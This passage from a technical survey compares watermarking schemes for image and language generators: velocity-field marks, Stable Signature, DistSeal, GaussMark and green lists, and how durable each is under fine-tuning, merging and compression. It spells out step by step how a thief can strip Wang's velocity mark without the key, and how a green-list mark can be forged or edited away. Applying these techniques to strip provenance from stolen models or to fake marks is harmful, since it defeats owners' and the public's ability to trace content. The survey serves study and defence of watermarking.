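The push adds up to zero over time, but it still changes the picture. Suppose the first half of the push raises one number in the half-formed picture by 0.010. The model's ordinary velocity depends on that picture, so it changes too, and might enlarge the shift to 0.011. The second half then lowers the number by 0.010, leaving a shift of 0.001.

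Wang proves that the distance between the marked and unmarked output distributions is at most

εA/(2π) + ε²B

A measures how quickly the effect of a push on the final distribution changes with the time of the push. If a push had the same effect at every moment, A would be zero and the two halves would cancel almost perfectly. The second term covers the remaining interactions between the push and the model, and shrinks quickly as ε falls. The limit applies to an ideal push, and the network's training errors add to it. Calculating the limit would require knowing how the probability of each partly generated image varies, which is hard to measure in 3,072 dimensions.

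Exact cancellation is possible in theory. Let δ(t) be the total shift that the push would have caused by time t if the model did not react:

δ(t) = (ε/2π) · (1 − cos 2πt) · P·c_m

This shift is zero at both ends. If the model calculates its ordinary velocity as though the shift had not happened, it has nothing to react to:

v(y, t) = u(y − δ(t), t) + ε · sin(2πt) · P·c_m

Every path then runs beside the original and rejoins it at time 1, so each starting noise still produces exactly the same picture.

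Wang evaluated both formulas directly, with the clean network and 100 steps. The exact version changed the final numbers by 0.00005 on average, compared with 0.0023 for the simple push. But a watermark has to be in the trained weights, and when Wang trained networks to imitate the two formulas, the advantage disappeared because training errors outweighed the difference between the formulas. The pictures changed by 0.051% with the exact version and 0.044% with the simple push.

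These percentages are the squared pixel differences between marked and clean pictures made from the same starting noise, divided by the squared pixel values of the clean pictures. In the main 32-bit models, where training moved the weights faster, the change was 0.162%, which corresponds to a typical pixel difference of about 4%. About a third of that 0.162% came from a faint offset that was the same in every picture, and 0.111% remained after the provider subtracted it. For comparison, switching the clean model to a more accurate method of solving its equation changed the pictures by 0.013%.

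Low-rank adapters gave a much larger change of 1.4%, or a typical pixel difference of about 12%. These are small add-on matrices that an owner can train while most of the original weights stay frozen, which saves memory. Wang used them to mark Stable Diffusion and Stable Audio, so the figure of 0.162% may not apply to large models.

The sine does reduce the effect of the push. Wang subtracted the push from trained models and compared the pictures they made with and without it. The squared change in the picture was 1.4% of the push's total energy for the sine and 14.1% for a constant push. But the total change from the clean model was only about a quarter smaller with the sine than with the constant push, again because of training errors. "Unchanged" therefore means that the marked model produces nearly the same pictures with nearly the same quality, though the mark may still leave a trace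 in them.

### Removing the push without the key

The method's main weakness is that the carrier is public. A thief who knows that the owner used sin(2πt) can find the part of the velocity that follows this wave and subtract it. Wang carried out this attack in three steps:

1. Query the marked model at 16,384 blends of noise and picture.
2. Estimate the direction in which the velocity rises and falls with the sine. This is approximately P·c_m.
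3. Subtract that direction, multiplied by sin(2πt), from every velocity the model produces.

Bit accuracy fell to 48% for 32-bit messages and 49% for 5-bit ones, no better than guessing. Wang repeated the attack on models marked with adapters, and the distance between generated and real pictures changed by less than 0.5%. The attack doesn't require retraining, a clean copy or knowledge of the key.

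The thief does not need to read the message to erase it. The key still keeps the message secret, because the thief sees only the combined direction P·c_m, which many different sets of secret directions and codewords would produce.

Subtracting a cosine wave instead of a sine left every message intact, so a thief who guesses the wrong carrier can fail to remove the watermark. Once the method is published, however, the thief doesn't need to guess. Wang therefore recommends the watermark only for non-adversarial auditing, where nobody is trying to remove it. For example, a company might use it to check which version of its model a cooperative partner is running. An informed attacker can also defeat the weight mark and some of the trigger marks, but few other removals take so little effort.

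### Would a secret carrier help?

Making the carrier part of the key does not hide it if the push is the same for every half-formed picture. The owner could replace the sine with an irregular wave to keep the thief from knowing what to subtract, but the training rule itself would reveal the wave.

The network learns to predict x₁ − x₀ on average. At any time t, its average prediction over all blends of noise and real pictures is therefore the average picture minus the average noise. Neither average depends on t, so in a well-trained clean model the average velocity over such blends is the same at the start, middle and end.

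A thief can use this by averaging the velocities at each of, say, 20 different times. In a marked model, these averages differ along a single direction, P·c_m, and the sizes of the differences trace out the secret wave. Training errors would make this pattern less clear, and the thief would probably need more queries than for a known carrier. But the thief could make the blends from the model's own pictures, so secrecy alone offers little protection.

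Networks also learn complicated carriers less accurately, and the finished pictures change more. In a separate experiment, Wang compared one sine wave for four bits with two alternatives, in which each bit had its own frequency or its own time slot (a quarter of the process). All the messages remained readable, but the error in the learned signal was 1.1% for the single sine, 4.7% for four frequencies and 8.2% for four time slots. The change to the finished pictures was 1.3%, 2.9% and 4.0%, respectively.

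A better defence might be to make the push depend on the half-formed picture as well as the time. If a secret feature of the picture decided the direction of the push, and both directions were equally common, the pushes would cancel in the thief's averages. The owner, who knows the feature, could still correct for it when reading the message. However, a network would have to learn this more complicated rule without changing its pictures too much, and a thief might look for subtler patterns than averages.

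### Models that write token by token

In a language model, the closest equivalent of the velocity field is the function that gives next-token probabilities for any text. *Protecting Language Generation Models via Invisible Watermarking* (2023) introduced GINSEW, which hides a wave in those probabilities. According to *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), GINSEW splits the vocabulary into two groups and shifts probability between them, following a cosine with a secret frequency. To find the mark, the owner measures how strongly the model's probabilities vary at each frequency and looks for a peak at the secret one. Wang's verifier does something similar when it multiplies velocities by the sine.

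*Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) adds a keyed push to the token scores at every step. It resembles a green list, but it concentrates the push on tokens that a second model considers likely. The change to a token's score is proportional to

q · (g − G)

where q is the second model's probability for the token, g is 1 for a green token and 0 for a red one, and G is the total probability of all green tokens. Suppose "grey" has a probability of 50% and is green, while "overcast" with 30% and "dull" with 20% are red. The changes are then +0.25, −0.15 and −0.10. They add up to zero, but the model still becomes more likely to choose "grey".

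The main difference from a flow-matching model is that a language model fixes each token as soon as it draws it. In a flow-matching model, a later push can largely undo an earlier one because no picture exists until the end. If a program made a language model favour green tokens in the first half of a reply and red ones in the second, the total counts might balance, but each half would still contain a detectable surplus of one colour. A mark on a language model's generating process is therefore also a mark on its output. GINSEW applies its wave during generation, so a thief with the weights can leave it out, as with a green list.

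### The four suspects

If suspect A's file contains a flow-matching model, the company can run it and query its velocities directly to check for the mark. Reordering the channels disturbs a weight mark but does not affect this check. The mark will still be there if whoever copied the file did not know about it or did not try to remove it.

Suspect B's service returns finished pictures, but the company needs velocities. The operator would have to provide them, and a dishonest operator could subtract the sine first.

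Suspect C might inherit the mark if the competitor trained the student on the source's velocities, but training on pictures alone would pass on much less of the signal. The company has nothing from suspect D except finished pictures, in which most of the push has cancelled out.

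## Who can read each mark, and with what access

The four places classify a watermark by where the owner reads it. But a mark that the owner reads from a picture may have entered through the sampling program, the weights or a separate editing program. The difference matters because only a mark in the weights comes along when someone copies the model. Three questions separate these cases:

- Where does the owner write the mark? This is the thing the owner changes, such as a program or a set of weights.
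- What carries the mark? This is the thing that holds the signal afterwards, and that a thief would have to alter.
- Where does the owner read the mark? This is the thing the owner measures.

Tree-Ring writes a pattern of rings into the starting noise. The finished picture carries the rings, and the owner reads them by running the generator backwards to recover the noise. Uchida's mark, by contrast, is written into, carried by and read from the weights.

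Researchers classify the same scheme differently depending on the question they start from. Wang groups Stable Signature with marks on generated content, because the owner reads it from pictures. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), a survey, calls it "model-targeted" and says it mainly protects ownership of the model. Xu and colleagues classify marks by purpose, so they count a mark in a language model's weights as text watermarking if it is meant to trace text.

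### Stable Signature

Many image generators first produce a latent, a compressed version of the picture. A separate network called the decoder then expands it into pixels. *The Stable Signature* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) writes its mark into the decoder's weights. The public code for Stable Diffusion added a mark after generation, and anyone could turn it off by disabling one line.

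The researchers first train two small networks together, one to hide a 48-bit message in a picture and the other, the extractor, to read it back after cropping or compression. They discard the first network and fine-tune the decoder to minimise

L = L_m + λ · L_i

L_m measures how far the message read by the extractor is from the owner's message, and L_i measures how different the picture looks from the original decoder's version. Fine-tuning the decoder with these two losses takes about a minute on one graphics processor, so a company can give each customer a decoder with its own message.

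The extractor detected 99% of unaltered pictures at a calculated false-positive rate of one in a billion. It detected 84% after cropping to a tenth of the picture, and 65% after a combination of cropping, brightening and compression. To trace a picture to a customer, the company compares the message with every customer's, and each comparison is another chance for a false match. To keep the overall false-match rate at one in a million, 41 of the 48 bits must match for one customer and 44 for 1,000. Fernandez and colleagues estimate that with 100,000 customers, the test would identify the right one for 98% of unaltered pictures and 40% of heavily edited ones.

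These rates assume that the extractor's bits behave like independent coin flips on unmarked pictures. At first they did not, so the researchers added a correction. Dao and colleagues still found that some keys flagged far more than the advertised 1% of unmarked web-page screenshots. Screenshots look alike, so the extractor probably returns similar bits for many of them, and a key that happens to match one will match others.

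### The generator or the decoder

Anyone who has the whole model can replace a marked decoder with an unmarked one. In January 2026, Rebuffi, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models*, compared marks in the decoder with marks in the generator, the network that produces the latent. Their method, DistSeal, begins with a small program that adds a 64-bit message to a latent and an extractor that reads it from the finished picture. They then train the model to produce marked pictures without the program, in one of two ways:

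- To mark the generator, they continue its ordinary training but replace the training latents with marked ones.
- To mark the decoder, they train it to turn an unmarked latent into the picture that the original decoder would make from a marked one.

They tested both on a diffusion model and on a model that builds pictures from tokens, much as a language model builds text.

| Model and place of the mark | Distance from real pictures | Average bit accuracy | Bit accuracy after compression, cropping and darkening |
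|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, generator | 10.90 | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Diffusion, decoder | 11.48 | 96.8% | 91.3% |
| Tokens, generator | 3.32 | 89.1% | 77.3% |
| Tokens, decoder | 3.62 | 90.6% | 69.8% |

Marking the generator gave slightly better pictures than marking the decoder, but the mark was read slightly less accurately on average. The choice depends more on which part a user is likely to change. Rebuffi and colleagues fine-tuned the marked generators with adapters on just 50 unmarked pictures. At the higher of the two training speeds they report, bit accuracy fell to 70% for the diffusion model and 65% for the token model. This kind of fine-tuning doesn't change the decoder, so a mark there would be unaffected.

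Replacing the decoder, by contrast, removes a mark in the decoder but leaves a mark in the token generator readable. When the researchers paired the marked generator with a different decoder, bit accuracy rose from 94.9% to 96.2%. They recommend marking the generator if an unmarked decoder is already public, and the decoder if the generator will be updated often.

DistSeal's generator version and Wang's watermark both change the network that turns noise into a sample, but the owner reads the two marks in different places. The push that Wang's watermark adds largely cancels by the end of sampling, so the owner has to look for it in the velocities. DistSeal's signal grows stronger as the image forms, and the owner reads it from the finished image. Using the marked diffusion model for only the last few steps still gave high bit accuracy.

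### GaussMark and a scaled output layer

*GaussMark* (Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari, 2025) marks a language model by adding a small random number to each weight in one matrix. The numbers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and together form the key, ξ. The marked model generates text at its usual speed with an ordinary sampling program.

To test a text, the owner goes back to the original, unmarked model. For each weight in the matrix, the owner calculates how much a small increase would raise or lower the logarithm of the text's probability. These numbers form a list called the gradient, g. The noise makes the marked model favour texts whose gradient points in a similar direction to ξ, so the owner measures how well the two agree:

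ψ = (ξ · g) / (σ‖g‖)

ξ · g is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient. Suppose there are only two weights, σ is 0.01, the noise ξ is (0.02, −0.01) and the gradient g is (3, −4). The sum is 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.10 and the length is 5, so ψ is 0.10/(0.01 × 5) = 2. For a text unrelated to the key, ψ follows a standard normal distribution, so about 2.3% of random keys would give a ψ of 2 or more.

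The test needs the full weights of the owner's model but not the suspect's, so the owner can test text from a service that keeps its model private. A school or newspaper could not run the test unless the owner shared the original model. The test also takes the prompt as an input. Guessing the wrong prompt may weaken the signal but does not raise the false-positive rate.

If the company gets the suspect's weights, it can subtract the original matrix and compare the difference with the noise. Reordering the units would disrupt that comparison, but the text test would still work because the model would write the same text.

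Detecting a GaussMark watermark takes one forward pass through the model to calculate the text's probability and one backward pass to find the gradient. The amount of computation depends on the kind of model. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) adapts the method to models that refine many tokens at once, and finds that marking adds almost no computation but detection requires too much to be practical. Block and colleagues found GaussMark somewhat harder to detect than a green list and less resistant to editing, though it affected text quality much less.

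Bao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Yet Another Watermark for Large Language Models*, also change the weights, but anyone with the key can read their mark without a model. The key selects half the vocabulary, and they multiply the output-layer weights for those tokens by 1.1. This raises a score of 5 to 5.5 and lowers a score of −2 to −2.2, but overall the selected tokens became more common. Counting them gave a z-score of 6.5, compared with 7.3 for a green-list watermark. The marked text was almost as predictable to a language model as unmarked text, while the green-list text was noticeably less predictable.

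Bao and colleagues used the same selection of words at every position in their experiments. With this method, changing the selection at each position would require a program to adjust the weights before each token, and a thief could leave that program out. But a fixed selection is easier to discover, because someone with enough marked text could look for words that appear too often.

### The schemes side by side

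*A Taxonomy of Watermarking Methods for AI-Generated Content* (Fernandez, Elsahar and colleagues, 2025) sorts content marks by when they are added. Post-hoc marks are added after generation. Out-of-model marks, such as green lists and Tree-Ring, are added during generation without changing the model. In-model marks are in the model's parameters. This distinction shows whether a mark will survive when someone runs the model with different software. According to *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), a developer can publish a model with an in-model mark without revealing the mark.

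The taxonomy does not show who can read a mark, because marks in the same category can require different access. Stable Signature, GaussMark and Bao's mark are all in-model, but reading Stable Signature requires an extractor, reading GaussMark requires an entire language model, and reading Bao's mark requires a list of tokens.

| Scheme | Written in | Carried by | Read from | The examiner also needs |
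|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, SynthID-Text | Sampling program | Text | Text | Key |
| Tree-Ring | Starting noise | Picture | Recovered noise | Key and a generator |
| Stable Signature | Decoder weights | Picture | Picture | Extractor and message |
| DistSeal | Generator or decoder weights | Picture | Picture | Extractor and message |
| GaussMark | One weight matrix | Text | Text | Key and the original model |
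| Bao's mark | Output-layer weights | Text | Text | Key |
| Instructional Fingerprinting | Weights | Planted answers | Replies to triggers | Triggers |
| SleeperMark | Generator weights | Triggered pictures | Triggered pictures | Trigger, extractor and message |
| Uchida's mark | Weights | Weights | Weights | Key |
| Wang's mark | Generator weights | Velocity field | Velocities | Key |

### Six levels of access

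The last column of that table lists what the owner can prepare in advance. The owner's access to the suspect varies more. The next table shows which marks become readable at each level of access, from least to most.

| Access to the suspect | Marks that become readable | Typical amount needed |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs found anywhere | Green lists, Tree-Ring, Stable Signature, DistSeal, GaussMark | A few hundred tokens or one picture |
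| Ordinary prompts | Planted answers, SleeperMark | One to ten queries |
| Chosen starting noise | Triggers hidden in the noise | A few pictures |
| Token probabilities | GINSEW | Probabilities for many tokens |
| Velocity queries | Wang's mark | Usually 4,096 queries |
| Weights | Uchida's mark, NeuralMark | The file itself |

An examiner who has only found outputs must work with them as they are. Rijo (2026) reports detection rates for textGrain, OpenAI's text watermark, in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. At a target false-positive rate of 1%, the detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages, but only 17% after someone changes a quarter of the words.

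An examiner who can send the model ordinary prompts can try triggers, and can also collect more text to look for an output mark carried by the weights. If such a mark raises the share of green tokens from 50% to only 55%, a 200-token reply gives a z-score of 1.4. Reaching a z-score of 4 takes 1,600 tokens, which the examiner can easily request but would be unlikely to find by chance. The examiner can also choose open-ended prompts, which leave the most room for a signal.

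**Chosen starting noise.** For comparison with the velocity mark, Wang trained an image generator to produce a pattern encoding 32 bits whenever it started near a secret point in the noise. To read this mark, the examiner must be able to choose the starting noise. Some programs accept only a seed, a number that fixes which random values they draw. The examiner would then have to find a seed for which all 3,072 values fell close to the secret point, which is practically impossible.

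GINSEW hides a wave in a language model's token probabilities. If a service shows probabilities, the examiner can read one with a single query. If it returns only text, the examiner can estimate a probability by repeating a prompt and counting the replies, but measuring a 50% probability with a standard error of one percentage point takes 2,500 repetitions.

An examiner who can query the model's velocities receives 3,072 numbers per reply for a small colour picture, so 4,096 replies contain about 12.6 million numbers, or 50 megabytes at the usual precision. The examiner can also choose any starting noise and follow the velocities to a finished sample.

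**Weights.** The examiner can run the model privately, which provides every other kind of access that the model allows.

### Is a mark in the velocities black-box?

Wang says that the owner can read a dynamics-level mark through "black-box velocity queries". This is useful against a private service only if four things are true:

1. The reading depends only on the velocities, not on the weights behind them.
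2. An operator can provide velocities without handing over the weights.
3. The suspect's operator does provide them, for half-formed pictures and times that the examiner chooses.
4. The velocities come from the model that makes the service's pictures.

The experiment with reordered channels supports the first point, because the message remained readable after the weights changed places. The second point is also sound, since a server can run the network and return only its answers.

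The third is the main difficulty. An ordinary image service takes a prompt and returns a picture, and its velocities never leave the server.

Wang says a flow-matching service might expose velocities so that customers can use their own solver or train smaller models to imitate the service. A solver is the program that decides when to request a velocity and how to combine the results. Customers could choose one that is faster or more accurate than the provider's, although a picture made in 100 steps would take 100 exchanges with the server. Wang uses this service to illustrate how the watermark could be used, but does not show that a suspect would run one.

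A less unusual service might also work. Suppose it accepts a half-formed picture x and a time t, and completes the picture in a single step. It then returns

x + (1 − t) · v(x, t)

If one value in the picture is 0.2 at time 0.25 and comes back as 0.95 at time 1, the velocity was (0.95 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.25) = 1. For this calculation to work, the service would have to use the examiner's half-formed picture without adding fresh noise. If the generator works on latents, the examiner would also have to undo the decoder, which introduces errors.

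An operator has good reason to refuse, because velocities help competitors train a copy. But an audit needs far fewer velocities than training does. Wang's student models that started from random weights trained on 64,000 velocities, about sixteen times as many as a typical reading uses, and their pictures were still about 1.4 times as far from real ones as the source model's. A provider could therefore let an auditor make a few thousand queries without revealing enough to train a good copy from random weights. A court might also find it easier to order limited velocity access than the handover of a company's weights.

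The fourth point depends on the operator's honesty. The examiner could follow the velocities from a chosen starting noise and compare the result with the service's picture from the same noise. This comparison would expose an operator who answered from an unrelated model, but it might miss one who had subtracted the sine, because that changes the picture very little.

Wang's abstract limits the method to "models that expose velocity queries", and the term "black-box" is fair for those models. The method does not cover an ordinary picture service like suspect B's, which does not expose such queries.

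### Who holds the detection key

A company that keeps its key private can still search for its own stolen models. But the people who want to check provenance are usually outsiders, such as readers, teachers and editors. They must either trust the company to run the test or get access to a detector.

Companies have been more willing to provide detectors for images than for text. OpenAI says in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (October 2026) that its tools for identifying images and audio are public, but that access to its text detector will start with researchers. It describes text watermarking and detection as early technologies with significant limitations. Anthropic's text detector is also open only to selected groups. Byrne (2026), in *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule …*, quotes the former OpenAI researcher Scott Aaronson, who welcomes the law but is "disappointed" that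 the public has no effective detection tools.

Private detectors are also harder for outsiders to check. OpenAI has not released its textGrain detector, so Dao and colleagues had to rebuild it from the company's technical report to measure its false alarms.

A trusted third party, such as a regulator or a court's expert, can hold the key instead. Fernandez and colleagues suggest giving Stable Signature's detector to news outlets and to platforms that share pictures. This avoids relying on the company's word, but each new holder could also leak the key. After a leak, the company can use a new key for new content, but it can no longer rely on the old one, because anyone might have used it to forge a mark.

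For a mark that proves ownership, a third party may need the key only during a dispute. With Adi's zero-knowledge proof, the owner could even convince a checker without revealing the triggers.

### What public detection costs

If a company publishes the key to a green list, anyone can test a text, but anyone can also remove or forge the mark. The 200-token text with 130 green tokens has a z-score of 4.2, and an editor with the key needs to turn only two of those tokens red to bring the score below 4. The editor could also forge a mark by raising the number of green tokens in a human-written text of the same length from 100 to 129, provided that no change turned the next token from green to red. Digital signatures prevent this kind of forgery because the key that checks a signature cannot create one. Anyone can therefore safely verify signed metadata, although it is easy to strip from a file.

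A public website can test text for a watermark without revealing the key. But a user can submit a marked text, change a few words and try again until the site no longer detects the mark. The company can make this harder by limiting the number of tests or by answering only yes or no, but both restrictions also make the detector less useful to honest users.

Public use also produces more false alarms, especially if the owner has drawn an unlucky key. For an advertised false-positive rate of 1%, Dao and colleagues propose a stricter threshold that allows for such keys. The owner divides the 1% risk into a 0.5% chance of drawing a bad key and a 0.5% false-positive rate with any other key. The detector then flags a text only if the calculated probability of so high a score is at most

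0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000025

or 1 in 40,000. If more than 0.5% of keys still had false-positive rates above 0.5%, the average over all keys would be higher than 1 in 40,000, which the threshold rules out.

The stricter threshold requires longer texts. For a green-list watermark, it raises the z-score needed from 2.3 to about 4.1. A text in which 65% of tokens are green would then need about 180 tokens instead of 60.

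This correction works only if the average false-positive rate is known for any text. Dao and colleagues believe that SynthID-Text's detector instead sets its threshold by scoring a sample of unmarked texts. That is reliable when people test text similar to the sample, but a public detector will receive everything from poems to computer code. On Python code, every key that Dao and colleagues tried produced a higher false-positive rate than intended.

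## Copying the weights and altering them

People who copy a model's weights usually round, prune, fine-tune or merge them. Hugging Face alone hosts more than 40,000 merged models, according to *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026). *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) calls a watermark "durable" if its owner can still detect it after such changes.

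Rounding to four bits leaves each weight only 16 possible values. Rounding and pruning both cause many small errors, but the tools for them are designed to change the model's outputs as little as possible, so they also tend to preserve any mark that shows in the outputs. A weight mark should survive too, because each secret sum covers hundreds of weights and their errors mostly cancel.

Fine-tuning uses new data, which normally carries no mark. Suppose people use two words equally often in some context, but a model trained to favour green tokens picks the green one 88% of the time. Fine-tuning on ordinary text pulls that figure back towards 50%. Fine-tuning an image generator on clean pictures likewise pulls its velocities back towards those without the owner's push. New data rarely contains secret triggers, so it does not directly oppose a trigger mark, but a model can lose responses it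 is no longer trained on. A weight mark should last longest, because the new data favours neither sign of a secret sum.

Merging averages the weights of two models. If one parent has a secret sum of 0.5 and the other has −0.2, the merged model has 0.15 and keeps the first parent's bit, but sums of 0.1 and −0.3 give −0.1, which flips it. The effect on outputs is harder to predict, but merging with an unmarked model should weaken the watermark. If it halved a green-list bonus from 2 to 1, the chance of picking a green word over an otherwise equally likely one would fall from 88% to 73%.

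### Four marks in one image generator

Wang put four marks through the same changes. Each carried 32 bits in a separately trained copy of one network, which generates pictures like those in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. The owner could read every message in full at the start. The four marks were:

- the velocity mark, with its sine-shaped push;
- a weight mark, written with Uchida's penalty;
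- a trigger mark, with a secret point in the starting noise as its trigger;
- a constant push on the velocity, which acted in the same direction from start to finish.

The constant push adapts spread-spectrum watermarking, an older technique that spreads a faint pattern across many values in an image. Wang read the push from the velocities, although some of it also reaches the finished pictures.

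The table gives the share of bits read correctly after each change. Fine-tuning lasted 1,000 steps, used clean pictures and updated all the weights.

| Change | Velocity mark | Weight mark | Trigger mark | Constant push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% pruning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4-bit rounding | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning | 73.3% | 100% | 56.3% | 46.1% |

After fine-tuning, the whole message could be recovered only from the weight mark. The velocity mark's 73.3% means 23 or 24 correct bits out of 32, and random guessing gets at least 23 right about 1% of the time. This is a trace of the mark, but it would be weak evidence in a dispute. The trigger mark's 56.3% is no evidence, because a network trained only on unmarked pictures got the same score.

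This ranking may not hold for other models or other versions of the marks. Wang tested one architecture on small pictures, with one marked source per method, and adapted the three rival marks from older designs. A stronger push or a larger penalty might have changed the results. The trigger mark was probably a poor representative of its kind, since *SleeperMark* passed its test in at least 93% of pictures after fine-tuning. The comparison also omits merging and any mark that the owner reads from finished pictures.

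### How much change the velocity mark can take

Wang tested the velocity mark more thoroughly, with five messages of each length and several strengths of each change. The last column shows the altered 32-bit model's distance from real pictures divided by the original clean model's distance, so a higher number means worse pictures.

| Change | Five-bit messages recovered | 32-bit messages recovered | Correct bits out of 32 | Distance ratio |
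|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.006 |
| 25% pruning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.006 |
| 50% pruning | 10% | 0% | 62.2% | 1.862 |
| 4-bit rounding | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.157 |
| 2-bit rounding | 0% | 0% | 50.7% | 3.777 |
| Fine-tuning, lower rate | 100% | 12% | 94.9% | 0.987 |
| Fine-tuning, higher rate | 77% | 0% | 71.3% | 0.967 |

Heavy pruning and rounding destroy the message but also ruin the pictures, whereas fine-tuning destroys the message and makes the pictures slightly better. The four-method comparison uses the higher learning rate, at which each step changes the weights ten times as much as at the lower one.

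Five-bit messages last longer than 32-bit ones because the whole push goes into one secret direction instead of being shared among 32 bits, but even reading all five bits correctly is weak evidence.

A damaged 32-bit message can be much better evidence. After fine-tuning at the lower rate, readings averaged about 30 correct bits, and random guessing gets at least 30 right only about once in eight million attempts. An owner who had committed in advance to accepting at least 28 correct bits would probably succeed, with a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000, whereas requiring all 32 would usually fail.

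In Wang's tests, fine-tuning did more damage to marks trained in with low-rank adapters than to marks trained in by updating all the weights. After fine-tuning at the lower rate, 55% of five-bit messages were still readable with adapters, compared with 100% with full updates. For 32-bit messages, the share of correct bits was 66.4% with adapters and 94.9% with full updates. This is a concern for the two large generators, which Wang marked with adapters.

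Whether the watermark survives also depends heavily on how many weights the copier retrains. In one set of adapter-marked models at the higher rate, fine-tuning only the adapters and a few other layers left 96% of five-bit messages readable, while fine-tuning every weight left 6% readable.

### Output marks in open language models

Distillation is a common way to train an output watermark into a language model's weights. The original model, with a green list added, acts as the teacher, and a copy learns to give the same biased probabilities without the list.

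Gloaguen and colleagues tested this method and GaussMark, which adds noise to one matrix of weights. They also tested the mark from *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024), which adds a fixed random offset to each token's score. They marked Llama-2-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, and generated 100 news passages of 200 tokens after each change to the model. The table shows the share of passages each detector caught at a false-positive rate of 5%.

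| Change | Distilled green list | GaussMark | Token offsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| 4-bit rounding (GPTQ method) | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| 50% pruning (WANDA method) | 100% | 97% | Not tested |
| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% | 93% |
| 500 steps of fine-tuning on web text | 35% | 48% | 24% |
| 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text | 22% | 29% | 23% |

The token offsets did well after the merge partly because of the formula used to combine the models. Gloaguen and colleagues used spherical interpolation, which follows an arc between two sets of weights instead of a straight line. Because the unmarked model had no offsets, an equal merge along the arc keeps 71% of the marked model's offset strength, compared with 50% along a straight line.

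Fine-tuning did not make the text worse by the standard measure, perplexity. Perplexity is lower when the text is more predictable to another language model. For the distilled green list, perplexity fell from 6.6 to 5.7 after 500 steps.

The type of fine-tuning data also matters, because the mark fades most in text of that type, which is the text the copier is most likely to produce. After 500 steps on mathematics problems, the three detectors still caught between 67% and 75% of ordinary news passages but did worse on mathematics. Scharff and colleagues found a similar pattern in the newer Llama-3.1-8B, at a stricter false-positive rate of 1%. Before fine-tuning, the detector caught almost 99% of both English and German texts. After fine-tuning on German, it caught 35% of the English texts and 14% of the German ones.

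### Training a mark to last

Training on more marked text makes a mark only modestly more durable. Gloaguen and colleagues distilled a green list into GPT-2 using nine billion tokens, more than 200 times the usual 40 million or so. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text, the detector caught 63% of passages at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 47% when the mark was distilled with the usual amount of data.

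Another approach trains the model to keep its mark through later fine-tuning. Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *OpenMarkX* that fine-tuning on ordinary text removed a mark, while fine-tuning on marked text preserved it. They therefore generate text that avoids the tokens the mark favours and estimate how training on it would shift the weights. During embedding, they train the model to keep its mark despite a shift in that direction. At a false-positive rate of 5%, their detector caught 70% of texts after 300 steps of fine-tuning and 37% after 1,500. The best earlier methods in their tests reached 48% and 23%.

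*WoE Wrote It?* (2026) watermarks mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks called experts. The watermark depends on certain experts, and a thief would not know which ones. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, 60.4% and 65.5% of texts from two such models were still detected, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The detection rate was 17% to 19% for a distilled green list and 37% to 39% for a version of GaussMark. Most of the drop in detection came in the first 500 steps.

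*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) builds several green lists into a model's last layer, and the meaning of the text so far determines how much each list counts. The detector compares how likely a text is under the marked model and under the unmarked original. The owner has to keep the original private, so the method cannot protect a model whose unmarked weights are already public.

OpenStamp survives compression better than it survives fine-tuning. Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard (2026), in *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification*, tested it on 64-token passages from two models. The detector caught 86% to 95% of the passages after 8-bit rounding or 30% pruning. After 500 steps of fine-tuning with adapters, it caught 29% from one model and 12% from the other.

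They also derived a formula that helps explain the difference. Let d be the amount the mark adds to a token's score, and r the amount that a later change adds. For small changes, the average evidence per token changes by about

Cov(d, r)

This is the covariance of the two amounts, weighted by the marked model's probabilities. It is negative if the later change tends to lower the scores of tokens that the mark raises. Rounding errors should raise and lower those scores about equally often, so the covariance should stay near zero. Fine-tuning on ordinary text tends to lower those scores, and the formula predicted the size of the resulting loss fairly well.

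Merging is easier to prepare for because it is a simple calculation. At each training step, Scharff and colleagues temporarily merge the marked model with its unmarked original in random proportions, and train the marked model so that the merged version still produces marked text. They tested this with two text watermarks other than the green list. After an equal merge with the original, the detectors caught about 88% and 87% of texts, compared with 7% and 2% after standard distillation.

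With this training, merging can make a weakened mark easier to detect. Scharff and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a green-list model on German and another on mathematics. The detector caught 17% of German texts from the first copy and 40% from the second, but 70% from an equal merge of the two. This is probably because both copies inherited the same mark but fine-tuning damaged it differently in each, so averaging reduced the damage more than the mark. The training did not help against fine-tuning alone. The detector caught 34% of English texts from the German copy, about the same as with standard distillation.

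### A proof that a mark is hard to remove

Christ and colleagues offer the strongest theoretical guarantee for their token offsets. They draw each offset from a normal distribution with standard deviation ε, and the offsets together form the key. The marked model uses tokens with positive offsets more often, so the owner tests a text by adding up the offsets of its distinct tokens and checking whether the total is high enough.

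The proof treats the original list of offsets, which may all be zero, as a point in a space with one dimension per token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the mark moves that point by about ε√50,000, or 224ε. A thief who knew the original point could simply go back to it. Without that knowledge, the thief has to guess a direction, and a random step typically makes only about 1/224 of its length in progress towards or away from the original. Christ and colleagues prove that removing the mark from the offsets takes a change of at least the order of

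εn / √(log n)

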